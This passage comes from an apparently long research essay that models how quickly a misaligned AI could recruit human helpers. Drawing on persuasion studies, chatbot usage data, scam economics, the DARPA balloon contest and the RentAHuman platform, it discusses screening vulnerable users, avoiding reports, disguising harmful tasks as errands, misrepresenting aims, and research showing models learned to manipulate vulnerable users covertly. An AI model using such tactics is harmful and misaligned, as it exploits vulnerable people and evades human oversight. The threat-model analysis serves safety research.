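The spread from minutes to years also can't be used as σ in the lognormal model, because the petition signers, the scam victims and Collin faced very different requests. Estimating how fast the quickest few would agree requires following a large group of people who received the same serious request and recording when each agreed, which none of these studies did.

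### Trust built before any request

A person may start talking with an AI long before it asks for their help. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people converse with general-purpose chatbots each week. Someone who used one for ten minutes a day would spend more time with it within eleven days than the romance-baiting study required with each partner. If that time builds the kind of trust that recruitment needs, part of the time it takes to win cooperation has already passed for a large share of humanity.

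Earlier use of the AI could matter a great deal for the first group of helpers. If the extra 30 days in the illustrative campaign were for building trust, earlier use could remove that delay, even though approaching more people at once could not.

However, a user who trusts a chatbot's advice may not trust it enough to do it a risky favour. A year of accurate answers is good evidence that the next answer will be accurate, but much weaker evidence about the system's goals or whether it would protect someone who got into trouble on its behalf. In ordinary use the chatbot helps the user, whereas a favour would help the chatbot and put the user at risk. The user might find the request alarming because the chatbot had never asked for anything before.

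Existing research bears on this only indirectly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which everyday exchanges with chatbots shifted people's political views, and other work in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Knowing that a message comes from an AI may therefore be less of a barrier than expected, at least for opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues also note a limit on their own findings: their AI competed against strangers, and it might do worse against someone the person already trusts, because text messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships, such as between friends. If people treat a familiar chatbot more like a friend than a stranger, the same effect would help the AI.

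However, little of a single conversation's effect remained after several months, and no effect on donations was detectable by then. Regular users have many conversations, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repetition sustains or compounds the effect.

The romance-baiting study more closely resembles a lasting relationship, but its participants believed they were talking to a person. Some grew suspicious during the week, but nearly all of those who did decided that their partner was human after all. When the researchers revealed that it was a chatbot, one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The study measured trust in a supposed human friend, and people might trust something they knew to be a chatbot much less.

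The requests in all these experiments were also small, so the results don't show whether long-term users of a chatbot would take a serious risk for it, or how quickly they would decide.

Even if trust does carry over, only some AIs could use it. A misaligned model running inside a popular chatbot would inherit its users' trust in the product. A system that had copied itself onto other servers, like the one in Karnofsky's small-scale scenario, would usually start as a stranger. It could pose as the familiar chatbot only if it could reach people through the same service.

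## Finding the people most open to persuasion

An AI could raise its compliance rate by arguing more persuasively or by approaching people who are already more likely to help. The second method, *screening*, raises the rate without changing anyone's mind.

Doubling the compliance rate, whether through better persuasion or through screening, brings in twice as many helpers from the same number of conversations. The two methods differ once the AI runs short of people to approach, because better persuasion adds potential helpers to the population, while screening only finds the existing ones in fewer conversations.

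An AI can screen people using what it already knows about them, such as their age, politics or past chats, without their noticing. Or it can contact people and screen them by how they respond. Responses should be more informative, but collecting them means approaching many people who will refuse, and some of them may tell someone.

Screening helps only if people differ a lot in how easily they are persuaded, the differences show early, and early signs predict what people do when a request demands a lot of them. There is good evidence that rare, extreme cases exist, but much less that anyone could identify or rely on them.

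### How much people differ

Research on political persuasion suggests that people differ rather little in how they respond to new information. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that almost everyone moves at least slightly towards the information, contrary to the common view that unwelcome information makes people hold their existing views more firmly. In a draft of the book, he writes that people move "in the same direction by about the same amount". According to EGAP, a research network, the book draws on 23 randomised experiments, in which groups with very different starting attitudes changed their minds in similar ways.

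Two larger datasets support the same conclusion. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested whether small average effects hide large effects in some circumstances. They ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people with 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign. The effects were small regardless of who sent the advertisement or which party the viewer supported. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared subgroups across 101,745 survey responses from 27 experiments and their replications, and mostly found similar effects in each subgroup.

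If people respond alike, *microtargeting*, or choosing a message to suit the recipient's known traits, should help little. Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, found that microtargeting beat other strategies by 70% or more in one of their two studies, but that matching messages to more than one trait brought no detectable further gain. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages in an experiment with 8,587 people. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to the reader made no detectable difference overall.

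In a much larger later test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. In some conditions the researchers gave the model the participant's opinion and reasons, and in others they also trained it on nine pieces of demographic and political information about each person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

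Some researchers read the evidence very differently. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, and cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. But that experiment compared GPT-4, given personal information, with human debaters, so the 81.2% includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had without that information. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews both sides, also mentions work in which messages matched to people's personality or values beat generic ones. Tailoring therefore probably has some effect, though the gain in the largest study was very small.

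A small gain from microtargeting, which tailors the message to the person, is only indirect evidence about screening, which selects whom to target. Records of real chatbot use also show that a few people are very far from average.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, a common estimate for late 2025, the first group would be about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each. OpenAI says that such rare conversations are hard to measure and that its estimates may change materially.

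Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that it had distorted users' beliefs or actions. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. In 0.076%, Claude did something with severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, such as confirming a delusion. The researchers also found signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). They think the true numbers are probably higher, because many people never return to a conversation to say what they did next.

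These are shares of conversations, and one person can have many, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's shares of users or converted into a number of susceptible people. Also, nobody in either dataset had agreed to help an AI. The figures do show that extreme responses to chatbots occur at rates of roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, which at this scale means a great many cases.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a forum essay about an AI that takes power by building popular support, gives a larger guess, that 25 to 30% of the public will readily switch to fanatical new beliefs. It refers to history in general terms but gives no data.

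### Why averages miss rare people

The experiments measure average shifts in opinion, while the usage records show rare acts of compliance, so the two don't conflict. Suppose that a message moves everyone by 5 points, except for one person in 10,000, whom it moves by 95. The average shift is then 5.009 points. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had almost 77,000 participants, the margin of error on the personalisation estimate was about 0.2 points, more than twenty times the 0.009 points that these rare people add. A study of 34,000 people would contain three or four of them, but the researchers couldn't tell who they were, because an experiment measures how two groups differ on average and can't show how one participant would have answered without the message.

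A few people may comply with a request even if nobody is unusually persuadable. Suppose willingness to grant the request follows a bell curve, and people help once they pass a threshold that one person in 10,000 has already passed. If a conversation raises everyone's willingness by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 2.2 people in 10,000 will be past the threshold. The conversation affects everybody equally, but it changes the behaviour of only about 1.2 people in 10,000, all of whom were already close to agreeing. Even if Coppock is entirely right about opinions, an AI would still find a few people who agree quickly.

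In this second example, the people worth finding happen to be near the threshold for one particular request and are not especially gullible. A different request would have different people near its threshold, which makes it harder for an AI to compile a general list of susceptible people.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this picture. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In the third of four experiments, the odds that the AI would change a participant's answer fell by about a quarter for each additional 10 points of confidence in that answer. Scores on a questionnaire about general susceptibility to persuasion were only weakly and inconsistently related to who gave way. The exception was *need for cognition*, the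 tendency to enjoy thinking hard, which went with greater resistance. People's confidence in their answer therefore seems to have predicted whether they gave way better than most of what they reported about their character. However, changing an answer to a physics puzzle has no real consequences, and people's reasons for refusing a dangerous favour may have more to do with character.

### Spotting a rare person in advance

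Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 are susceptible to some request. An AI has a test that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test flags 80 of the susceptible people and 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 80 of the 10,079 people on the AI's list, or 0.8%, are susceptible.

Statisticians call this a *base-rate* problem. When a trait is rare, even a small error rate among people without it produces far more false alarms than true cases. OpenAI faces this problem when looking for users at risk, and notes that a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

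How much the problem matters depends on what the test is for. Before revealing a plan to someone, an AI would need to be nearly certain that the person is susceptible, so a probability of 0.8% is useless. But if the aim is only to waste fewer conversations, the test is very good. The flagged group of 10,079 people contains 80 who are susceptible, while a random group of the same size would contain about one.

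A second test could narrow the list further. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave 164 people, 64 of them susceptible. The mistakes would probably be related, though, because whatever made an ordinary person look susceptible on the first test would often do so on the second.

The figures of 80% and 1% are also generous. No published test comes close to them for a demanding request. A poorer test that caught 20% of susceptible people and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would produce a list of about 100,000 people with 20 susceptible people on it, only twice as many as in a random list of the same size.

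Language models can sort people's conversations by what is visible in them. When Sharma and colleagues checked their main classifier against human judgement, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of the human's on a four-level scale. They also found that distorted beliefs and actions were more common where users were vulnerable, were strongly attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. This doesn't show that a model could use these traits to screen people in advance, because the same model judged both the user's attachment and the user's actions from the same conversation. The attachment may not have been visible before the action. OpenAI reports that signs of risk can be subtle, scattered over many messages and clear only with time, even to the company that holds the records.

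The best evidence that an AI might learn to do this by itself comes from a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. They learned this because it won more approval, without being told to look for vulnerable people. Targeting so few users also made the manipulation harder to notice, because a check on typical users would have found nothing wrong.

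That result shows that the incentive can produce the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of how well screening would work on people. The simulated users were also language models, and may have revealed their vulnerability more clearly than a person would. The vulnerable share was 2%, which is 200 times the share in the example of 100 in a million. The models' incentive was a good rating, which they received immediately. An AI asking for real help might wait weeks to find out whether it had chosen the right person, so it would have much less to learn from.

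### When a conversation costs almost nothing

Fraudsters have long dealt with base rates. In 2012, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research used base rates to explain the old puzzle in his paper's title, *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* Most people have heard of the emails that promise a share of a West African fortune, so a more believable story would presumably get more replies.

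The fraudster wants to avoid getting more replies. *Why Nigeria?* (2012), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, explains that sending the emails takes little effort and most of the work is dealing with people who answer. Someone who corresponds for a while before seeing through the story takes up time and pays nothing. An absurd story puts those people off at the start. The few who still reply are the most likely to pay, so the victims screen themselves for the fraudster.

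Herley treats the choice of victims as a classification problem like the one above, with a gain for each success and a loss for each failed attempt. He shows that as victims become rarer, the number a fraudster can profitably find drops much faster than the number who exist. Making victims ten times rarer can cut the number found by a factor of 1,000. When victims are very rare, the fraudster can't make money without a good test for identifying them, and can't develop one without first finding many victims.

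Both results depend on failed attempts taking a lot of resources, and they would take fewer for an AI. For the same million people, with each success worth 100 units, the table shows the total gain from pursuing only the flagged people and from pursuing everyone. It leaves out the resources used by the test and by successful attempts.

| Cost of a failed attempt | Gain from pursuing the 10,079 flagged people | Gain from pursuing all 1,000,000 |
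|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | −1,999 | −989,900 |
| 0.01 units | 7,900 | 1 |
| 0.001 units | 7,990 | 9,000 |

At a cost of one unit, pursuing people isn't worthwhile even with the good test. At a hundredth of that cost, pursuing only the flagged people yields a good return, and pursuing everyone just about breaks even. At a thousandth, it is better to ignore the test and pursue everyone, because the test misses 20 of the 100 susceptible people and saves almost nothing. Advance screening is therefore less necessary when conversation costs little, and an AI that couldn't predict who would give way might simply talk to everybody to find out.

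However, a failed attempt can also expose the AI. A misaligned AI that needed to stay hidden could lose everything if one of the people it approached alerted the right person, whereas a fraudster who annoys 10,000 people loses little because everybody already knows that such emails exist. If one person in 1,000 reported an unsuccessful approach, pursuing everyone in the example would lead to about 1,000 reports, and pursuing only the flagged people would lead to about ten. So an AI might still need a good test of who is persuadable even if conversations took almost no computing time, and defenders would receive fewer reports about an AI that had one.

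The AI would then face another form of the problem Herley describes, because it would make mistakes on real people while learning to screen them. An AI inside a popular chatbot could avoid some of these mistakes by studying conversations that people had started for their own reasons. Those conversations would show how users respond to advice or sympathy, but not how they respond to a risky request, because nobody has made one yet.

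Fraud also differs from recruitment in that a victim only has to send money, while a helper has to be useful. A filter that leaves only the most credulous people may exclude the most capable helpers.

### From an early sign to a costly act

Warmth towards a persuader may be a poor early sign that someone is open to persuasion. *Sensed but Not Told* describes recent studies in which researchers varied an AI's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about giving to charity. The changes affected how much participants trusted the AI and how much empathy they felt, but had no consistent effect on how much they gave. The most trusting participants may still have been the most generous. But an AI that increased someone's trust couldn't assume that they would donate, let alone do a bigger favour.

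Past agreement has similar limits as a predictor. In one group in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI gave correct advice on the first four questions, and nobody told the participants whether their final answers were right. Among those who initially disagreed with it, the AI persuaded 65% on the first question and 100% on the fourth. On the fifth question, it argued against the correct answer that each participant had been surest of, and its success rate dropped to 38%. The 100% comes from only 18 conversations, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable. Still, the group's earlier agreement would have been a poor predictor of its response to a harder request, even within a single session.

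Sharma and colleagues found people who took serious steps after talking to a chatbot. Some ended relationships, moved home or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them, and most of those who had acted on a distorted belief went on believing it. These cases show that a chatbot can lead some people to take such steps. But usually the user already held the belief and asked the AI to confirm it, which it did. An AI that wanted help with its own plan would have to persuade that person to work on something they hadn't been thinking about. The study contains no evidence on how often that would work.

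Religious recruitment shows the effects of persuasion over a longer period, since joining a demanding group requires a large commitment and observers can count who stays. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, which critics accused of brainwashing its converts. She followed about 1,000 people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. More than 90% of them didn't join, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later.

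Everyone in Barker's group had accepted an invitation and given up at least a weekend, which is a stronger sign of interest than replying to a message. Yet fewer than one in ten of them joined, and most of those who did soon left. Even a 4% rate, however, is 400 times one in 10,000, and an AI seeking a single act of help might not need the person to still be loyal two years later. In one respect the comparison is too favorable to the AI, because the church's recruiters had days of face-to-face contact with each person, among other believers and away from home. The figures also leave out everyone who turned down the invitation, so the share of all the people approached who joined would be lower.

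An AI might be a better recruiter than the Unification Church. The writers nostalgebraist and Scott Alexander argued about how much better. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted it could become a "super-Hubbard" who attracts even people with no inclination to join a cult. Perhaps the best founders in history had already come close to the limit of what is possible.

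Alexander thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who claimed that a scale stops at its most extreme known value. Socrates, for example, might have concluded from the winters in Athens that nothing gets much colder than 40 degrees Fahrenheit. People accepted absolute zero as a real limit only once careful experiments and a theory supported it, and nothing comparable exists for persuasion. Alexander also thought Hubbard's was the wrong record to beat, because we don't call more successful leaders cult leaders. Hitler joined a party of 55 members and went on to rule Germany, and Muhammad began by converting his own family and friends.

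Alexander is right that nobody has established a limit, but this doesn't show how much room there is above the best human persuaders. His examples are hard to interpret because he picked people who succeeded. Many people with great charisma probably lived in places where nobody wanted what they offered, and are now forgotten. Alexander's answer is that racism and discontent are always around, yet there has only been one Hitler. That would be more convincing if some leader had done the same in a second country, under different conditions.

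The dispute matters less than it might seem for parallel recruitment, which needs only ordinary human skill at persuasion. A super-Hubbard has to win over people who would normally stay away, but an AI that only wants the few who are quickest to agree can ignore them.

An intermediate possibility is that most people are open to *some* persuader even though no single persuader can move most people. An AI that could play many different parts would then reach people whom any one founder would miss, and there would be no fixed group of susceptible people to find. Research on opinions gives this little support so far. Tailoring adds less than a point in the largest study, and *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* found no reliable benefit from pairing people with similar conversation partners in eight experiments on subjects such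 as abortion and immigration. But these experiments matched people on a few broad traits, and an AI that had talked to someone for a year would know much more about that person.

Alexander's examples also give little reason to expect speed. Hitler reportedly won over some opponents in a speech or two, but he took more than 13 years, most of them in full public view, to go from joining his party in 1919 to becoming chancellor in 1933.

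## People who are willing before they are asked

The Soviet engineer Adolf Tolkachev offered his help to the CIA without anyone having to persuade him. Similarly, many people would do an odd job for a stranger who pays, or give an afternoon to a cause they already support. An AI that asks such people for help doesn't have to change their minds, so the only delay is the time it takes to find them, explain the task and wait for them to do it.

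An already willing person and a susceptible person can look the same from outside, because both agree quickly. If the AI asked for help without trying to persuade them, only the willing person would help. The number of susceptible people an AI wins over depends partly on its skill at persuasion. Even an AI without that skill could recruit willing people, whose number depends on the request and the population.

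People's willingness to help depends on the task. Someone who would deliver a parcel for $30 may refuse to break a window for $3,000. Presumably, fewer people will agree as a request demands more of them or becomes more plainly harmful. How quickly the number falls probably depends on whether they help for pay, out of conviction, or because they don't know what the task is for.

### Ten balloons in nine hours

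A 2009 contest provides unusually detailed evidence of how fast willing people can come together. That December, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the continental United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to report all ten locations. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010), an account by the winning team from MIT, reports that a senior analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had called the task impossible by conventional intelligence methods. The team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours before the start, then found all the balloons in 8 hours and 52 minutes, roughly two days after its first invitation.

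The team paid people for recruiting as well as for searching:

1. It set aside $4,000 for each balloon.
2. The person who found the balloon would get half of that, $2,000.
3. Whoever had recruited the finder would get $1,000, the person who had recruited the recruiter would get $500, and so on back to the person who had joined through the team directly.
4. The team promised to give whatever remained to charity.

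In a chain of r people, the person in position k receives 4,000 / 2^(r − k + 1) dollars. A chain of three costs the team $3,500, and a chain of four costs $3,750. A chain of any length costs less than $4,000, because the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never reaches 1.

Under the MIT scheme, people who told a friend about the contest earned money if the friend found something, whereas if only the finder had been paid, they would just have added a competitor. The finder got $2,000 however long the chain of recruits was, so a new recruit had no reason to bypass the friend who had told them and sign up directly. Pickard and colleagues prove that, under fairly broad assumptions, inviting all your friends is the best response if everyone else does the same.

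The scheme sped up recruitment but didn't make it self-sustaining. The average participant brought in only 0.8 others, and recruitment dies out when that number is below one. The sign-ups formed 845 separate referral trees, each starting with someone who came to the team directly. The largest tree had 602 people, but the average was about five, so the reward multiplied the number of direct arrivals by about five. The team still needed hundreds of people to hear about it some other way.

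In *The limits of social mobilization*, Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues asked whether the result was a fluke. They simulated the search 500 times, with recruits spread across the country according to census data. The simulated teams found all ten balloons in 89% of the searches, and the successful searches took a median of 2.3 days from the start of recruitment. These results relied on generous assumptions that each recruit also alerted 400 people who would report a balloon without signing up, and that each person could find any balloon within 2 km. With fewer than about 200 such people per recruit, or a smaller radius, the success rate was poor. The researchers call the 11% failure rate, even under the generous assumptions, a significant risk.

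The silent helpers seem to have been real. People outside any recruitment tree reported five of the ten balloons, and the MIT website had about 100,000 visitors but only 4,400 sign-ups. MIT's nine hours was the best time among some 4,000 teams, of which DARPA considered between 50 and 100 serious. Because of this selection effect, it shows how fast such a search can go but is a poor predictor of the next one's speed.

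Rutherford and colleagues based the response times in their simulation on data from a viral email campaign. The delay before people forwarded the message followed a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1.5 days and a standard deviation of 5.5 days, which gives a median of about nine and a half hours and a σ of about 1.6. In the earlier illustrative campaign, where 100 of the 10,000 people approached eventually help, the tenth helper arrived at about day 17. With the email delays, the tenth would respond after about 70 minutes. Forwarding an email takes a few seconds and carries no risk, so these delays are close to a lower limit on how long people take to react to anything, and they don't include the time needed to carry out a task.

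Later contests were less successful. In the State Department's Tag Challenge, teams had 12 hours to photograph five actors playing thieves in five cities in Europe and the United States, using only a mug shot. The winning team found three of them, though none of its members lived in any of the cities. In DARPA's Shredder Challenge of 2011, a team from the University of California, San Diego, invited the public to help reassemble shredded documents, and saboteurs joined and took apart what the volunteers had assembled. The balloon scheme was also open to cheating. A finder who invented one false identity and "recruited" it could collect $3,000 instead of $2,000. Pickard and colleagues saw no successful case of this, possibly because the contest ended before anyone thought of it.

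An AI that recruited this way would face the same risks from cheats and saboteurs, and would find it very hard to keep the search secret. The balloon team recruited quickly because everyone who heard about the contest had a reason to tell their friends. Participants also knew who was asking and why, and could see that finding a balloon harmed nobody.

### An AI as the employer

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, gives some idea of whether people will work for an AI. People list their skills, location and hourly rate. AI agents (programs that can carry out a series of actions by themselves) can search the profiles, offer work and pay for it.

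RentAHuman's sign-up figures are its own claims, and the early ones don't agree. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports 130 sign-ups by the first morning, 1,000 a day later and another 145,000 the day after that. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* gives the founder's figure of 10,000 within 48 hours. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers after two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), and more than 590,000 by 11 March. It has since advertised over 787,000 profiles. If these numbers are roughly right, more than two thirds of all sign-ups came in the first two weeks, when the press was writing about the site.

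There was almost no work for them. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*, published within days of the launch, reports the site's count of more than 81,000 workers and around 80 AI agents. A few weeks later, Futurism's *Liberation Day* described holding up signs in public places as the standard job. Becher reports 11,300 active listings in March, or about one for every 50 workers, but that figure may be far too high, because in February the site had apparently counted places for workers as listings. When Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every public listing on 20 February, they got 303, while the homepage showed 12,049. The 303 listings had places for 12,049 workers in total, because some were for hundreds of people to do the same thing, such as follow a social media account.

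Few of those places led to a job. Mehta and Deshkumar's preprint gives inconsistent fill rates, 0.8% in one passage and 2.4% (295 filled places) in another. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no worker. The site's co-founder Patricia Tani told reporters in March that people had done more than 5,500 jobs. Her figure could be right if the site had hidden or deleted most finished listings, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

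The market hadn't grown much by the summer. On 31 May, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, 980 from RentAHuman and one from a rival site. Clients had already cancelled 531 of the listings, and only 779 offered an actual task. A third site had no jobs.

It is also unclear how many of the clients were AIs. In YeckehZaare's sample, 72 of the 779 tasks had a label naming an agent or bot as the client, and these came from only 20 display names. The labels are weak evidence either way, since clients or the site assign them without any check. In February, 99 of the 303 listings arrived through software connections instead of the ordinary web page, yet the site labelled 300 of the 303 clients as human. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, which no person would do by hand, though a person could easily have written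 a script to do it.

The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work there for $5 an hour, but no bot contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. When he applied for jobs himself, one AI agent sent him ten messages within 24 hours about delivering flowers to Anthropic on behalf of a startup. For another job, putting up flyers, the contact changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi and then told him the flyers weren't ready. He earned nothing in two days, and every task he came across was advertising for an AI company. Rogers thought that human founders were micromanaging many of the supposedly independent bots.

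The site is weak evidence that AIs already hire people on their own initiative, but much better evidence that people are willing to work for them. The idea of an AI client apparently didn't deter the hundreds of thousands who signed up, and the median listing in February drew 29 applications. Rogers lost his two days to disorganised clients, and an AI with money and a real task would have found willing workers.

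Working under an AI may even bother people less than working under a person. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 382 people did production tasks in the game Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or both. The AI gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but the workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker emotional reaction to being judged by a machine. The experiment tested whether people tolerate low pay for harmless work, so it doesn't show that they would overlook a harmful purpose as calmly.

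### When the job looks wrong

Some of the work on RentAHuman was already dubious in its first weeks. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted 35 of the 303 listings into six kinds of abuse, including fraud with online accounts and posing as somebody else at work. (Elsewhere they count 51 abusive listings, so the total is rough.) A listing that asked for accounts in bulk drew 87 applications, and one from a client who wanted an impostor for job interviews drew 72, both well above the median. Applying takes little effort and no commitment, and some applicants may not have realised what they were applying for. Still, signs that a job was improper apparently didn't deter everyone who wanted the money. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, cautions that the figures come from one platform at one moment, and that researchers need to repeat the measurement before anyone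 generalises from it.

When researchers paid people to download and run an unexplained program on their home computers, 22% of those who saw the offer did it for one cent and 43% did it for a dollar. The participants had no way of knowing that the program was harmless, and higher payments drew in more people who understood the risk. But paying a hundred times as much only about doubled the share, so many of those who accepted would have done it for almost nothing. More than half of the people refused or ignored the offer even at a dollar. The danger was also mostly to the participants' own computers, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would knowingly hurt someone else for money.

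The closest evidence on people who are willing before they are asked comes from ordinary employment. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, by Schneider, Brun and Weber, finds that jobs people regard as immoral pay more, and that people who are more willing to act immorally mind such jobs less and are more likely to take them in laboratory experiments. An employer who offers extra pay for distasteful work therefore doesn't need to know in advance who has few scruples, because those people are more likely to accept. Herley described the same kind of self-selection in fraud victims, and it would reduce an AI's need for advance screening. But most jobs that people consider immoral are legal, while people offered money for a crime are also deterred by the risk of prison and the possibility that the offer comes from the police.

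Some people will commit a serious crime for money from a stranger. Since 2022, European governments have blamed Russian intelligence services for hiring people over messaging apps to carry out arson and vandalism, and courts in Britain and Poland have convicted some of those involved. These cases are much less useful for estimating how common such people are, because court records leave out those who ignored the offer, those who took the money and did nothing, and those who were never caught. Even a complete list of attacks wouldn't give a compliance rate, because it would still leave out the first two groups. Court files are also a poor source for the time between first contact and attack, since prosecutors may know when the attack took place but not when the contact began.

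Whether pay can recruit enough people depends on how many are needed and how fast. If one willing person in 100,000 is enough, the evidence suggests that a recruiter can find one by offering money, even for a serious crime. But if a plan needs a hospital administrator or an engineer at a power plant, few people may hold the position, and most of them already have a salary and a career to lose.

### People who believe in the cause

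A person who believes in a cause may accept risks that no reasonable payment would cover. Tolkachev took the CIA's money, but he also hated the Soviet system, and he kept spying for years even though he expected execution if the KGB caught him. For small requests, sympathisers also seem to be the easiest people to persuade, as in the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues.

A hostile AI could appeal to causes unrelated to AI, or find people who already sympathise with AI systems. In 2022, for example, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He made his case publicly, against Google's confidentiality rules, and Google dismissed him. LaMDA was far weaker than today's systems, and there is no sign that anyone had planned to recruit him. Other people might feel attached to one chatbot, as a small share of ChatGPT's users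 seem to, without holding any view about AI in general.

It's hard to say how many people would go as far as Lemoine. Opinion polls on whether AIs deserve moral consideration wouldn't settle this, because a respondent gives up nothing by saying yes. Lemoine was also speaking out, which many people admire. Someone who wants AI systems to be treated well may not want an AI to take power, and might be horrified by a request to do something that would injure people.

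The main limit on recruiting people through conviction is that believers help with what they believe in, and may refuse to help with anything else. An AI whose aims matched theirs could tell them the truth and get committed helpers, but an AI with other aims would have to misrepresent what it was doing. Its helpers would then be loyal to a goal it didn't have, and could turn against it as soon as they found out. A person who only wanted to be paid might not bother to do so. A misaligned AI attempting a takeover would probably find far fewer people willing to support its actual goals than people willing to support some story about them.

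### People who don't know what the task serves

The largest group of willing people is those who see nothing wrong with the request. A courier doesn't ask what is in the box, and a person who photographs a building for $20 may reasonably assume that an estate agent wants the picture. They don't need special beliefs or extra pay to agree.

As the plan behind a request becomes more harmful, people who know about it should become harder to hire. Those who don't know about it react only to what they can see, so they stay just as willing as long as their own part looks ordinary. Once that part is plainly dangerous or illegal, their ignorance no longer helps the AI, which again has to look for people who would do it for money or conviction.

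It can be very hard to tell what a small task is for. Seven of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar classed as reconnaissance paid workers to telephone a public library and report the answers in a fixed format to a computer program. This could have been preparation for fraud, but it could equally have been a company checking the opening hours in its database. The workers couldn't have known which, and even the two researchers, who had the whole set of listings, had to guess from the pattern. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that a marketplace filter that judges each task separately will miss harm that comes from combining harmless-looking steps.

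Common-law courts have long called someone an innocent agent if they carry out a criminal act without knowing the facts that make it a crime, and they hold the person behind the act responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that AI agents can commit physical crimes in this way through people they hire on ordinary platforms such as Upwork. Responsibility becomes more diffuse with each instruction, from user to agent and from agent to worker. If the agent acted against its user's wishes, there may be no guilty human in the chain, and so nobody the threat of prison could have deterred.

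People who don't know the purpose of a request don't always help quickly, however. Lasse Collin didn't know that he was helping an attacker, and he still took up to 14 months to hand over access to XZ Utils. People who don't know the purpose have no moral objection to the request, but those who look after money, keys or code are still ordinarily cautious. Help comes quickly when a stranger would normally be allowed to make the request, which includes errands but excludes most kinds of privileged access.

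Unlike people who know they are doing something illegal, unwitting helpers also have no reason to delete messages or stay quiet. Someone who thinks they photographed a building for an estate agent will mention it to friends, and will probably tell the police everything if asked. The work tends to leave records too, because a client who can't be there wants evidence that the job was done. Of the 779 tasks in YeckehZaare's sample, 37% required a photograph and 31% required something that identified the worker.

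## Why many helpers need not add up to a capability

An AI with money to spend could probably find a hundred people within days to run errands. How much they could accomplish together depends on how their work combines, and in some projects adding a thousand more people like them would make no difference.

### How people's work combines

In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner published a classification of group tasks that researchers still use. Three of his classes matter most for recruitment:

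- In an *additive* task, contributions add up, as in a tug-of-war. Every pair of hands counts.
- In a *disjunctive* task, one success is enough. A team solves a riddle as soon as one member does.
- In a *conjunctive* task, every part must succeed. Climbers on one rope move at the pace of the slowest.

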